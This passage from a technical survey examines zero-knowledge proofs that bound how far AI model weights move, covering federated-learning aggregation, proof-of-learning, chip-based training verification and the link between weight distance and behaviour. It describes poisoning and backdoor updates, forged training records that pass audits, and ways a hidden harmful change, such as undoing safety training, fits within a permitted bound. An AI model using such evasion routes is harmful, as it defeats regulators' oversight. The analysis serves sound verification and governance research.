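| RoFL | exact | 6 | the server has to abort |
| ACORN, basic version | exact | 7 | the server has to abort |
| ACORN, robust version | exact | 9–13 for 1,000 clients | the sum goes ahead |
| *Armadillo* | exact | 3 | the sum goes ahead |

EIFFeL can check any condition on an update, but each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients. RoFL and ACORN avoid that growth and limit either the update's L2 norm or its largest entry. The later RiseFL system replaces the strict check with a statistical test, so its bound is approximate.

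*Armadillo* combines encryption of the updates with the four-squares proof. Its clients do about 1.6 times as much computation as those of the robust version of ACORN, but computing the complete sum can be up to 8.9 times faster because it takes fewer rounds. Each client proves all its claims in one inner-product argument, whose folding messages take up about 1.3 KB for an update with a million entries (own calculation). The server checks the clients' proofs in one batch, and each additional client adds a few milliseconds.

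The privacy guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol, though the server may try to learn what it can from the messages and collude with some clients. *Armadillo*'s parameters also assume that at most 5% of clients are corrupt and at most 5% drop out.

### Lattice-based systems

Several newer systems use lattice cryptography to resist quantum computers. *TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) returns to two servers but gives nearly all the work to one. It has an exact version that uses elliptic-curve-style commitments and an approximate version that uses lattices. In the lattice version, a client needs 0.79 seconds for an update with 262,144 entries on a machine with 36 virtual processors. Clients need 13.8 seconds in Elsa and 73.4 seconds in Prio, two earlier systems.

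Standard lattice proofs of this type have a slack factor that grows with the square root of the vector's length. TAPAS splits the vector into blocks and proves a bound on each, so the slack depends only on the block's length. This doesn't necessarily tighten the bound on the whole update. If the server lets every block use the full allowance, the norm of an update with k blocks can reach √k times the limit for one block, which brings back the original slack (own calculation).

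The lattice proof is also long. Its challenges take only three values, so a soundness error of 2⁻¹²⁸ requires 81 repetitions, each with a masked copy of the whole update (own calculation).

*LZKSA* (Lu and Lu, 2025) presents another lattice system, whose norm bound is exact in theory. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) runs it with 50 clients on models with 19,000 to 11.2 million weights. For models with up to 62,000 weights, the checks add less than 0.2 seconds to each client's time.

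Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou argue that LZKSA's proofs are neither sound nor zero-knowledge. To prove that an entry x is at most B, the client sends μ + cx, where μ is a mask and c is the challenge. The server accepts if the result is at most (c + 1)B. This works only if μ is small and not negative, and the protocol doesn't enforce this. With B = 10 and c = 11, a cheating client with x = 11 can choose μ = −1. The result is 120, which equals the limit, so the server accepts.

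Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou say that a similar attack defeats the L2 proof. The mask is squared in that proof, so it cannot be negative, and a cheating client would instead need the sum to wrap around (own reasoning). They say that LZKSA doesn't prevent wraparound either. They also point out that the client skips the usual step that makes its responses independent of the secret, so a server could recover the secret by averaging. Until someone repairs these proofs, the speeds that Liu and colleagues report are not evidence that a secure check is equally fast.

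### The acceptance test in ZKFL-PQ

The test described for Lansiaux's system, ZKFL-PQ, is thousands of times looser than its theorem claims. According to the theorem, updates longer than a threshold τ almost never pass. The client sends z = y + cw, where w is the update and y is a random mask whose entries have a standard deviation of 12τ. The server accepts if z is no longer than 1.5 × 12τ × √d, where d is the number of weights. The simulated model has 108,996 weights, so this limit is about 5,900τ, or about 29,700 with τ = 5 (own calculation).

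Even the malicious updates of length 16,500 could pass. Lansiaux doesn't say how large the challenge c can be, but the argument for zero-knowledge requires the mask's standard deviation to be at least 12 times the length of cw, so c can only be 0 or 1 for an update of length τ. With c = 1, a typical mask has a length of about 19,800, and adding the malicious update brings the total length to about 25,800, which is within the limit (own calculation). Larger challenges would catch such an update, but the mask would then be too small to hide honest updates.

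Lansiaux nevertheless reports that the system rejected every malicious update and kept accuracy at 100%. The test as described cannot explain that result. The system also encrypts only 512 of the 108,996 weights and adds up the rest unencrypted, so the server sees more than 99% of each update.

### Effects on poisoning

In a poisoning attack, an attacker tries to corrupt a shared model through the updates sent to it. In many known attacks, the attacker sends updates with very large norms to outweigh those of honest clients. Rothblum and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which bounding the L2 norm of updates was effective against a large family of realistic attacks. They add that no method can prevent poisoning completely.

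The results depend heavily on the limit. Liu and colleagues set it relative to the median update and tested it against clients that scale up their updates. Detection accuracy was 95–96% at 1.5 times the median, though 4–5% of malicious updates still got through. Accuracy fell to 33–34% at 5 times the median, and to 82–87% at half the median, which was too strict. The attackers did not try to forge proofs, so these figures measure the effect of the limit, not the strength of the cryptography.

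Other attacks stay within the bound. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that rely on small changes and others that optimise the update to pass a particular defence. Lansiaux concedes that a norm bound does not stop subtle changes, updates in a harmful direction or backdoors, which make a model misbehave only in response to a trigger. *ByzSFL* (2025) likewise describes norm checks alone as insufficient for real robustness.

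Some systems therefore also check the direction of an update by computing its cosine similarity to a reference, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In tests by Liu and colleagues, raising the similarity threshold from 0 to 0.8 increased detection accuracy from 63% to 95% against updates with a manipulated direction. In another of their tests, an attack reduced a model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, from 83.8% to 19.5%. Limits on the L2 norm, the largest entry and the direction brought accuracy back to 80.1%. The test doesn't separate the effect of the L2 limit from that of the other two.

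Lesaignoux and colleagues filter updates mainly by direction and set no L2 bound. The server, which is the main prover, publishes a proof that it computed the similarities correctly, excluded the outliers by the stated rule and added up the remaining updates. Accuracy fell by less than 4% on average under the attacks they tested, and the proofs took minutes to produce and check. An outside auditor can check the server's work without seeing the updates, but the server sees every update in full.

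### From many clients to one developer

The basic method also works for a developer with secret weights. PINE and *Armadillo* both combine an exact sum of squares with a rough test for wraparound, and neither step depends on how the vector was produced. The developer only has to add a commitment to the base model, which is public in federated learning but secret here.

However, a vector of 7 billion model weights has 700 times as many entries as the longest vector in PINE's cost analysis and about 27,000 times as many as the longest in TAPAS's tests. PINE's additional data would probably still be only a few megabytes, because it grows with the square root of the number of entries. At TAPAS's measured rate, the lattice proof would take almost six hours, and its 81 masked copies would fill about 1.1 TB at two bytes per entry (own calculations).

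The encoding would also need a finer step than PINE's, and possibly a larger field. PINE's step is 2⁻¹⁵, or about 0.00003. If an update of length 1 is spread evenly over 7 billion weights, each entry is about 0.000012 and would round to zero (own calculation).

With only one prover, the protocol is simpler but a loose bound does more harm. A developer doesn't need secure aggregation or a way to handle clients that drop out, and gains nothing from batch checking across clients. But federated learning averages the updates, so if one client in 1,000 gets an update of length 50ε accepted, it moves the shared model by only 0.05ε, whereas a developer who gets the same update accepted for a single model moves it by the full 50ε (own calculation).

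The reference model also changes, since federated clients measure each update from the latest shared model. Small changes can therefore add up over many rounds. A regulator that wants to limit the total change should require every new version to be close to the weights it originally tested.

Federated learning's assumptions about servers fit a regulator less well. PINE would require the developer to give shares of its update to two inspectorates, which could reconstruct the update if they colluded. Everyone else would have to trust that both had done the checks properly. If the developer instead published a non-interactive proof, anyone could check it, and the developer would not have to hand over any shares. Federated systems can often accept an honest-but-curious server because its operator wants a good model and has little reason to approve bad updates. An inspectorate may be under political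 pressure to approve or reject a model, so other parties to a treaty would want to check the proof themselves.

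## Can a distance bound show how a model was trained?

A distance proof compares two sets of weights but does not show how the developer got from one to the other. Training on declared data, training on undeclared data and editing the weights by hand can all produce the same distance. A distance bound can still help to check a training run if the developer saves the weights at many points during training, because an auditor can then repeat the steps between two of those points and compare the result with the saved weights.

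### Proof of learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed such a check for disputes over who trained a model and for customers who pay someone else to train one. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each computed from one batch of data. The check has five stages:

1. The developer saves the weights every k steps. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint. The developer also records the settings, the order of the data and a hash of each batch.
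2. The developer encrypts this record for the auditor, signs it and publishes it with a date.
3. The auditor tests whether the starting weights look like a fresh random draw. If training started from an existing model, that model needs a training record of its own.
4. The auditor loads a checkpoint and repeats the next k steps with the recorded data.
5. The auditor accepts the stretch if the result lies within a set distance of the developer's next checkpoint.

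The distance can be the L2 distance, in which case the tolerance in the last stage corresponds to ε. The test of the starting weights is sensitive enough that, on average, a single training step was enough to make the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, fail it.

Jia and colleagues have the auditor repeat the largest updates in each pass through the data, because they expect a forger's errors to be easiest to see there. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) describes a variant in which the auditor picks stretches of training at random after the developer has published hashes of the checkpoints.

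Longer stretches between checkpoints save storage but make the audit slower. Suppose training makes 200 passes through the data with 390 steps in each, as in the tests by Jia and colleagues, and the auditor repeats one stretch per pass. With a checkpoint after every step, the auditor repeats 1/390 of the training and sees about 40% of the data. With one every 39 steps, the auditor repeats a tenth of the training and sees nearly all the data (own calculation from their formula).

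### Why a repeated run gives different weights

The tolerance is necessary because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) traces the varying order of additions to the design of GPUs. A GPU splits each large sum among thousands of threads. Different GPU types have different numbers of computing units, so they split the sum differently, and variable memory delays can also change the order.

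The differences between repeated runs grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues repeated runs of ResNet-20, a smaller image classifier, with the same starting weights and order of data. They compared the distance between the original and repeated models with the distance between two models trained independently from different starting points. The first distance was about 0.1% of the second after a single step, but 96% after the full run. An auditor therefore has to check short stretches of training and can't just compare the final weights.

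### What a zero-knowledge version would leave unproved

Proof of learning requires the auditor to see the full checkpoint at the start of each stretch and the data that follow it. A zero-knowledge distance proof could hide both weight vectors in the final comparison. The developer would commit to every checkpoint during training. After the auditor picked a stretch, the developer would repeat that part of the training, commit to the result and prove that the result lies within ε of the original checkpoint from the end of the stretch. For a model with 7 billion weights, committing to 1,000 checkpoints would take about 230 to 280 hours on one GPU at the rates Liang and colleagues measured (own calculation).

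But the proof would not show that the developer had repeated the training. The developer could commit to a second copy of the saved checkpoint, call it the result of the repeated run and truthfully prove a distance of zero. If the auditor repeats that stretch of training instead, the comparison is trustworthy, but the auditor then has the weights and can compute the distance without cryptography (own reasoning).

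The missing piece is a proof that the repeated steps followed the declared procedure, and such proofs take far more computation than a distance proof. Several systems for proofs of training exist:

- For logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input feature, Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, estimate that a 2023 protocol by Garg and colleagues would need about 145 hours to prove 1,000 passes through 262,144 examples.
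- For neural networks, Srivastava and colleagues cite 22 minutes for one batch of 16 inputs to VGG-11, an image classifier. That figure comes from work by Abbaszadeh and colleagues.
- VeriLoRA proves one step of LoRA fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds. A run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days (own calculation).

These systems use whole numbers in a finite field, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPUs carried out. To connect the two, the developer could prove that the whole-number version of a stretch of training produces certain weights, and then use a distance proof to show that these weights lie within ε of the real checkpoint (own reasoning). This may be the best use of distance proofs for checking training, though it would still depend on a tolerance.

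### False training records and the choice of ε

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a training record takes at least as much work as training the model. Later researchers disproved this by producing false records that passed the check. Srivastava and colleagues cite several such results and attribute them to the check's tolerance, because a test that allows rounding noise also allows other differences of the same size.

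A false training record can also satisfy a distance bound, and proving the bound cryptographically doesn't change that. Even a zero-knowledge proof with a soundness error of 2⁻¹²⁸ would establish beyond reasonable doubt only that two checkpoints are within ε of each other.

Jia and colleagues require ε to be larger than the greatest honest error and smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. That range is very wide for short stretches of training, and the successful forgeries show that the upper limit is far too high. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) gives a basic reason: the test reduces a very long vector to a single number, so many different checkpoints can satisfy it. Jia and colleagues also suggest setting the tolerance to the average size of a few training updates. With that tolerance, the test might miss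 a few undeclared steps (own reasoning).

An auditor who has to use a tolerance should therefore set it just above the honest error for the particular model, hardware and stretch length. The auditor should measure that error independently, because it also depends on settings that the developer chooses. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, a very high learning rate increased the error sharply. An exact distance proof is better here than one based on random projections, whose slack factor would widen the tolerance further. Even with a tight ε, small departures can add up over hundreds of stretches, because the bound applies to each stretch separately (own reasoning).

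Shorter stretches allow a smaller ε but need more storage. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that comparing weights at every step would take more than 140 times the storage of their own method and would still leave some statistical error. They also mention a later check by Choi and colleagues that withstands several of the known forgeries. This check works only for supervised learning, and it assumes that a model temporarily fits its most recent training data unusually well, which may not always be true.

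### Shavit's proposal for governments

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) brought this test into AI governance. It proposed a way for governments to check that nobody has used large numbers of AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. Firmware on each chip would save the weights held in its memory at random moments and log a hash of them. The developer would keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, using a register of who owns each chip.

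The logged hash ties the training record to something that a chip held. Each chip usually holds only part of a model, so the developer has to produce weights that match the hash and a training record that leads to them. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the auditor would check the record by repeating selected stretches, as in proof of learning, with a small L2 tolerance.

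Shavit wants the test to withstand a stronger opponent than Jia and colleagues assumed. In an ownership dispute, the forger typically has the final weights but not the true training record, and gains nothing if forging takes more work than training. A government hiding a forbidden run has the true record and might be willing to spend twice the cost of training on a convincing false one. Shavit therefore asks for a "Proof-of-Training-Transcript" that even such a government would find hard to forge, and leaves its design as an open problem.

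Shavit suggests some partial defences. Developers could commit to the settings and the order of the data before training starts, when they can't yet know which weights a chip will log. This is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data as it goes. Requiring developers to generate the starting weights from a short public seed would stop them from presenting one long run as several short ones. Auditors could also keep some tests secret.

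To protect the developer's secrets, the repeated steps would run on a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The auditor would learn only whether the check succeeded. Using the cluster would ensure that the steps were repeated correctly, but it would also remove most of the need for a zero-knowledge distance proof, because the cluster can compare the weights itself.

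The forgery problem was still open two years later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes proof of learning in one of its six proposed layers of verification. It lists several unsolved problems for that layer, including how to test for code and data designed to pass a check that repeats only part of the training.

### Removing the tolerance

If a repeated run gave exactly the same weights, the auditor could just compare hashes and would not need ε, since any difference would be evidence of an error or a lie.

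Srivastava and colleagues exactly reproduced the training of ResNet-50, with 23 million weights, and the fine-tuning of GPT-2, with 117 million, across three types of Nvidia GPU. Their trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each intermediate calculation, which removes most of the differences between GPUs. Rounding fails only when two GPUs get results on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if one gets 1.4999 and the other 1.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 1 and 2. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded when a result is close to a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way.

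The trainer and the auditor each store hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint at which the two runs disagree. For a million checkpoints this takes about 20 comparisons (own calculation). A judge then has to repeat only the disputed step, so neither side can win by making an unsupported accusation. However, the auditor needs the data and settings to repeat the entire run, so the developer cannot keep the training secret from the auditor.

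### A design for the largest training runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed combining exact repetition with zero-knowledge proofs. Nobody has built the system yet. It would work like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the starting weights, the data and a detailed specification of the training procedure. The specification itself stays secret.
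2. During training, the developer's GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step and add the hashes to a public chain. Devices on the network cables, ideally owned by the auditor, separately hash the traffic between machines.
3. Once the chain is fixed, the auditor reveals a random seed that selects which steps and which numbers to check. The auditor can't change the seed after committing to it, and the developer can't learn it early.
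4. The developer reloads the weights for a selected step, repeats it and proves in zero knowledge that the selected numbers are correct and match the published hashes.

The network devices provide evidence outside the developer's control. Without them, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.

The proofs would cover the GPUs' floating-point arithmetic, including the rounding, whereas *zkLLMPoT* uses a whole-number version of the computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would split each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, and check that each multiplication, addition and rounding follows the official rules. They estimate that one multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, which are the basic equations in such a proof. The auditor would check 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each large matrix product. If 1% of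 the entries were wrong, the probability of missing all of them would be about 10⁻²⁰.

The developer could also promise to keep training computation below a set limit. Each proof would update a running total and show that the total remains under the limit. A distance bound could not show that the developer kept this promise, because a long training run can end close to where it started.

### What the design would cost

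Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to need about three years for a deployable proof of concept, compared with six to ten years for special-purpose chips. They put the slowdown from exact repeatability at 1.6% to 8.2%. Hashing would bring the developer's total overhead to about 2% to 10%.

The range from 1.6% to 8.2% comes from measuring the slowdown on Llama 7B with eight H100 GPUs, where it grew with the length of the training texts. That range was then applied to a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, which used about 16,000 GPUs. Runs of that size often split individual matrices among GPUs. In tests of that arrangement, the settings that made results repeatable cut communication speed between GPUs by 64% to 89%. A custom program might avoid most of this loss, but nobody has tested one in a full run.

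For comparison, the paper quotes an estimate by Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. The new design has low overhead because it checks only a tiny random sample, not because it makes proofs that much faster. At 90 constraints per multiplication and a million constraints per second, one GPU can prove about 11,000 multiplications per second, while a GPU in training performs about 100 trillion. Proving the whole run this way would take roughly 10 billion times as much computing as training (own calculation from the paper's figures).

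The example plan has 10,610 challenges over 100,000 training steps, and most challenges cover only a single operation. It would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. If a developer broke the rules in only ten steps, the challenges would have about a 35% chance of missing all ten (own calculation).

The most thorough challenge, described as covering a full step, would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. But this estimate assumes 2,048 tokens. A run of this size with 100,000 steps would average about 156 million tokens per step, so the proof would cover about 1/76,000 of a step (own calculation). The auditor would also have to choose parts of each batch at random, or pay far more.

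Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. The riskiest is building a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how each weight should change. They want one in native floating-point arithmetic for a language model with at least a million weights, and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. The design also does not yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres, all common in current frontier models.

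Even exact repetition would not entirely remove the problem of tolerance. Chips occasionally produce a wrong result without warning, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. An auditor would have to excuse these errors without also excusing deliberate changes, which the researchers list as an open problem.

### Closeness to the best possible model

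Tan and colleagues (2025) ignore the training history and instead prove that a hidden model is within a bounded distance of the best possible model for a committed set of training data. They call this property optimum vicinity.

A model can be biased even if its training record is honest, because training depends on a random seed, and a developer can train many models with different seeds and keep the one that best suits its purposes. Tan and colleagues trained 1,000 extra logistic regression models on each of five datasets. On one dataset, at least one of these models reversed the reference model's prediction for 13.5% of the cases where the reference model had been fairly confident. Trying 1,000 seeds would multiply the cost of training a frontier model by 1,000, so this is mainly a concern for small models (own reasoning).

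Nobody has to know the best model to prove that another model is close to it. Training tries to minimise a loss L, which measures the model's errors on the data. The loss is strongly convex with constant μ > 0 if, for any two weight vectors u and v,

L(v) ≥ L(u) + ∇L(u)·(v − u) + (μ/2)‖v − u‖².

Here ∇L is the gradient, the vector of slopes. The condition means that the loss curves upwards at least as steeply as a parabola in every direction, so it has a single lowest point. Writing the inequality a second time with u and v exchanged, and adding the two, gives

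(∇L(u) − ∇L(v))·(u − v) ≥ μ‖u − v‖².

Now let u be the developer's model w, and v the best model, w_best. The gradient is zero at the lowest point, so ∇L(w_best) drops out. The left side is then at most ‖∇L(w)‖ · ‖w − w_best‖, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Dividing both sides by μ‖w − w_best‖ gives

‖w − w_best‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / μ.

For example, with one weight w, the loss 2(w − 3)² has μ = 4 and is lowest at w = 3. At w = 3.1 the slope is 0.4, and dividing by μ gives 0.4/4 = 0.1, the correct distance from the minimum (own calculation).

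The exact value of μ is usually unknown, but developers often add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss to keep the weights small. If the original loss is convex, μ is then at least λ, so the verifier can divide by λ instead. The developer only has to prove that the gradient, computed from the committed data and weights, has length at most λε, which is again a proof that a hidden vector is short. Tan and colleagues keep an upper and a lower limit for every number in the calculation, so rounding can make the proved bound looser but never false.

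For logistic regression, they proved values of ε below 0.01 on all five datasets, in 13 minutes to almost five hours. At ε = 0.01, none of the 1,000 nearby models they sampled for each dataset reversed a confident prediction. The proof's size doesn't depend on how long training took. In a Boolean circuit, which computes with single bits, the proof needs up to 246 times fewer gates than proving 1,000 passes through the data. In an arithmetic circuit, which computes with field elements, it needs up to 4.6 times fewer multiplications. For support vector machines, it needs up to 370 times fewer gates and up to 16 times fewer multiplications.

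The method does not work for deep networks, because their loss is not convex. For example, the loss (w² − 1)² is lowest at −1 and 1, but its gradient is also zero at the local maximum at 0, which is a distance of 1 from either optimum. A penalty with λ of at least 4 would make this loss convex, but it would also move the lowest point to 0, so the best model under the penalized loss would have learned nothing (own calculation).

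Tan and colleagues accept that their technique can't replace proofs of training for neural networks in general. They cite work that rewrites the training of some networks, including some with self-attention, as a convex problem. But the rewritten problem generally has different variables, so a bound on them would not directly limit the distance between the original weights. A more realistic use of the technique would be for a simple classifier that a developer trains on a large model's outputs without changing that model's weights (own reasoning).

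## Does a small change in weights mean a small change in behaviour?

A distance bound limits how far the weights move, but a regulator cares about what the model does. The bound supports a safety claim only if every change within it is harmless. Experiments on language models show that some harmful changes are smaller than those made by ordinary fine-tuning. Two updates that move the weights the same distance can also have opposite effects.

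### The Lipschitz argument

Suppose a model's outputs change by at most L, called a Lipschitz constant, for each unit of L2 distance that its weights move. If a proof shows that the weights moved by at most ε, then no output changed by more than L × ε. A regulator who knew L could therefore choose ε to match a tolerable change in behaviour. This is the best case for a distance bound, and Shang and colleagues state the bound in this form.

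The trouble is that L can be enormous. In a deep network, each layer works on the output of the one before, so a small change in an early layer can grow at every later one. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives a formula for a chain of q layers. Let K_ℓ be the most that layer ℓ's output can change per unit of change in its own weights, and Q_ℓ the most it can change per unit of change in its input. Then L is at most

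K_q + Σ_{ℓ<q} Q_q · … · Q_{ℓ+1} · K_ℓ.

With 12 layers, as in the smallest GPT-2, and with every K equal to 1 and every Q equal to 2, this comes to 4,095. An ε of 3.0 would then allow an output to change by more than 12,000, which is too loose a bound to be useful (own calculation).

The problem is worse for attention, the step in which a language model relates words to each other. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that attention has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its inputs are bounded.

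In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained models whose Lipschitz constants they could calculate. These constants describe sensitivity to changes in the input, not the weights, but the two are linked because the effect of changing an early layer's weights depends on how strongly the later layers respond to their inputs. A model with 145 million weights and a constant below 10 predicted 21.2% of words in internet text correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model's accuracy, they had to let the calculated bound on the constant rise to 10²⁶⁴.

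The true constant is probably far smaller. When Newhouse and colleagues ran that model on a sample of text, the largest internal value they saw was 160, so the model was operating far from the worst case. But computing a network's exact constant is hard, so a regulator would usually have only an upper bound too loose to be useful.

Measuring how much an edit damages a model gives a lower limit on L. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting two weights of the language model OLMo-1B to zero raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 13 to about 48,000. No weight in the scanned matrices is larger than 0.83, so this edit moved the model by at most 1.17. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so the loss rose by 8.2, or at least 7 per unit of distance. L is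 therefore at least 7, and with ε = 3.0 the limit on the change in loss, L × ε, is at least 21. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 word fragments gives a loss of 10.8 (own calculation), so the Lipschitz argument at ε = 3.0 can't rule out an update that makes this model worse than random guessing.

### What a distance of 3 allows

In each layer of GPT-2, one feedforward matrix turns 768 numbers into 3,072, so it has 2,359,296 weights, which is 1,536 squared. With ε = 3.0, a fine-tuner can either change every weight by 3/1,536 (about 0.002) or change one weight by 3 and leave the others alone (own calculation). Both updates have a Euclidean length of 3, so a distance proof treats them as equal.

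Their effects can differ a great deal. Consider what each update does to the matrix's output for an input of length 1:

- If every weight changes by 0.002 with a random sign, the changes mostly cancel. The output moves by at most about 0.16.
- If every weight changes by 0.002 in the same direction, the changes add up for an input whose entries are all equal. The output then moves by 3.
- If a single weight changes by 3, the output moves by 3 for an input that is zero everywhere except at that weight's position.

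Averaged over random inputs, the typical change is about 0.11 in all three cases (own calculations), so the L2 distance does measure one aspect of behaviour, the average effect on random inputs. But the inputs inside a trained model aren't random, and a harmful update may only need to affect a few of them.

### How far ordinary changes move the weights

Most measurements give a relative distance, which is the L2 distance divided by the length of the original weights. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compares thirteen pairs of released models. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures both supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, where it learns from scores on its own answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) covers reinforcement learning both with LoRA and on all weights.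 Its table is inconsistent about percentages, so its values are treated as fractions below. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) follows already fine-tuned models through five more training updates.

| Change | Relative distance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with LoRA, 32 billion weights | about 0.015% | *What Broke & Why* |
| Reinforcement learning on all weights, 14 billion weights | about 0.11% | *What Broke & Why* |
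| Reinforcement learning | about 0.14% | Meng and colleagues |
| Rounding 32-bit weights to BF16 | about 0.15% | own calculation |
| Five further updates | 0.31% and 0.54% | *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.35–0.94% | Meng and colleagues |
| Preference training and reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B | under 0.5% each | Altaf |
| All post-training, seven released models | 1–13% | Altaf |
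| Storing weights in 4 bits | roughly 10% | own calculation |
| Specialising a model in code or mathematics | about 100% | Altaf |

The 4-bit figure assumes normally distributed weights that share a scale in groups of 64. Developers often compress, or quantize, a model this way to save memory. If a regulator tested the full-precision weights and the company deployed a 4-bit copy, ε would have to be at least 10%, hundreds of times the distance of the LoRA run in the table. The company could avoid this by having the regulator test the compressed model.

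Honest updates therefore differ in length by a factor of several thousand, depending on the training method and how long training runs. A bound that suits reinforcement learning would exclude most instruction-tuning updates.

### Small changes with large effects

Altaf took the small model Qwen3-0.6B before post-training and added random noise to each weight matrix, equal in length to the developer's update to that matrix. The model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The developer's update instead produced an assistant that scores 64.5%. Both the noise and the update would pass a distance proof with the same bound.

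OLMo 2 1B is more relevant to safety training, because its developers published the model after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning moved the weights by 9.8%. The next two stages, preference training (in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning, moved them by less than half a percent each. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists adherence to safety rules among the purposes of such training. Undoing both of these stages would move the weights by less than 1%, so any ε large enough to allow supervised fine-tuning would also allow someone to undo them (own reasoning).

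The size of an update also doesn't show whether a model has learned preferences. Altaf trained one model on real preferences and another on the same pairs with a random half swapped, which leaves nothing to learn. The two updates had the same length, but the first model preferred the better answer in 65% of new cases and the second in 51%, which is about chance.

Some of the smallest damaging edits are to single weights. Subramanian and colleagues ruined the text prediction of five models by zeroing between one and six weights in each, at positions that earlier researchers had identified from unusually large internal signals. In five other models, zeroing the two largest weights they found had almost no effect. One of these was Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose largest weight is 1.20. That edit changed the model's weights by a larger distance than the edit that ruined OLMo-1B (own calculation).

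These edits are not realistic attacks, because a regulator would notice a ruined model at once. But they show that the distance needed for a large change in behaviour depends on where in the model the weights change. A deliberate change can also be compact. Subramanian and colleagues describe TinyLoRA, which other researchers used to improve a model's mathematical reasoning by training just 13 numbers. Fixed matrices spread the effect of those numbers over whole layers.

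### Choosing ε

Shang and Chen advise setting ε to two or three times the distance measured in trial runs. In the later version of their work, Shang and colleagues measured distances of 0.3 to 2.9 for GPT-2's feedforward matrices and set ε to 3.0 for all of them. Following the advice would instead have given a bound of 0.6 to 0.9 for the matrix that changed least and 5.8 to 8.7 for the one that changed most (own calculation). The measured distances are also puzzling, because LoRA normally leaves these matrices unchanged, and Shang and colleagues don't explain why the matrices changed.

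The margin leaves a lot of room for a second, hidden change. Two unrelated updates to a large model are nearly at right angles, so their squared lengths add up. If the honest update has length d and ε is 2d, the fine-tuner can keep the honest update and add another of length about 1.7d. If ε is 3d, the addition can be 2.8d long (own calculation). For OLMo 2, where the supervised stage moved the weights by 9.8%, that room is 17% to 28%, compared with less than 1% for the two stages that came after it.

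A fine-tuner can also shrink an update that is slightly too long. Altaf multiplied the whole post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B by about 0.75. The model's score on the school mathematics problems rose from 62.3% to 65.8%, although its score on harder science questions appeared to fall by about three points. Shrinking a harmful update might also preserve much of its effect.

In these measurements, no value of ε allows ordinary instruction tuning while excluding harmful changes. A tight bound is still useful to a developer who only wants to make a small correction, because it rules out most of what a longer training run could do. A bound of 0.3% to 0.4% would allow the reinforcement learning runs in the table, with the recommended margin, and reject nearly all the supervised ones.

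A loose bound can instead show that one model descends from another. The weight vectors of two unrelated models are nearly at right angles, so if they have equal length, they are about 141% apart (own calculation). A bound of 30% would separate such a pair from the seven ordinary post-training updates in Altaf's sample, though not from all specialised models. Altaf found that the published OLMo 2 1B base model and the supervised model supposedly made from it share only their architecture. The supervised model seems to have started from an intermediate checkpoint on a separate branch, which is about 10% away from it. A company that had committed to the wrong base by mistake would have found out when it tried to prove the bound.

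### Large distances without a change in behaviour

The reverse also fails, because a model can move far without changing at all. Each feedforward layer contains many neurons whose contributions the next step adds up, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. Take a network with one input x and two neurons,

f(x) = 5 · max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, 3x).

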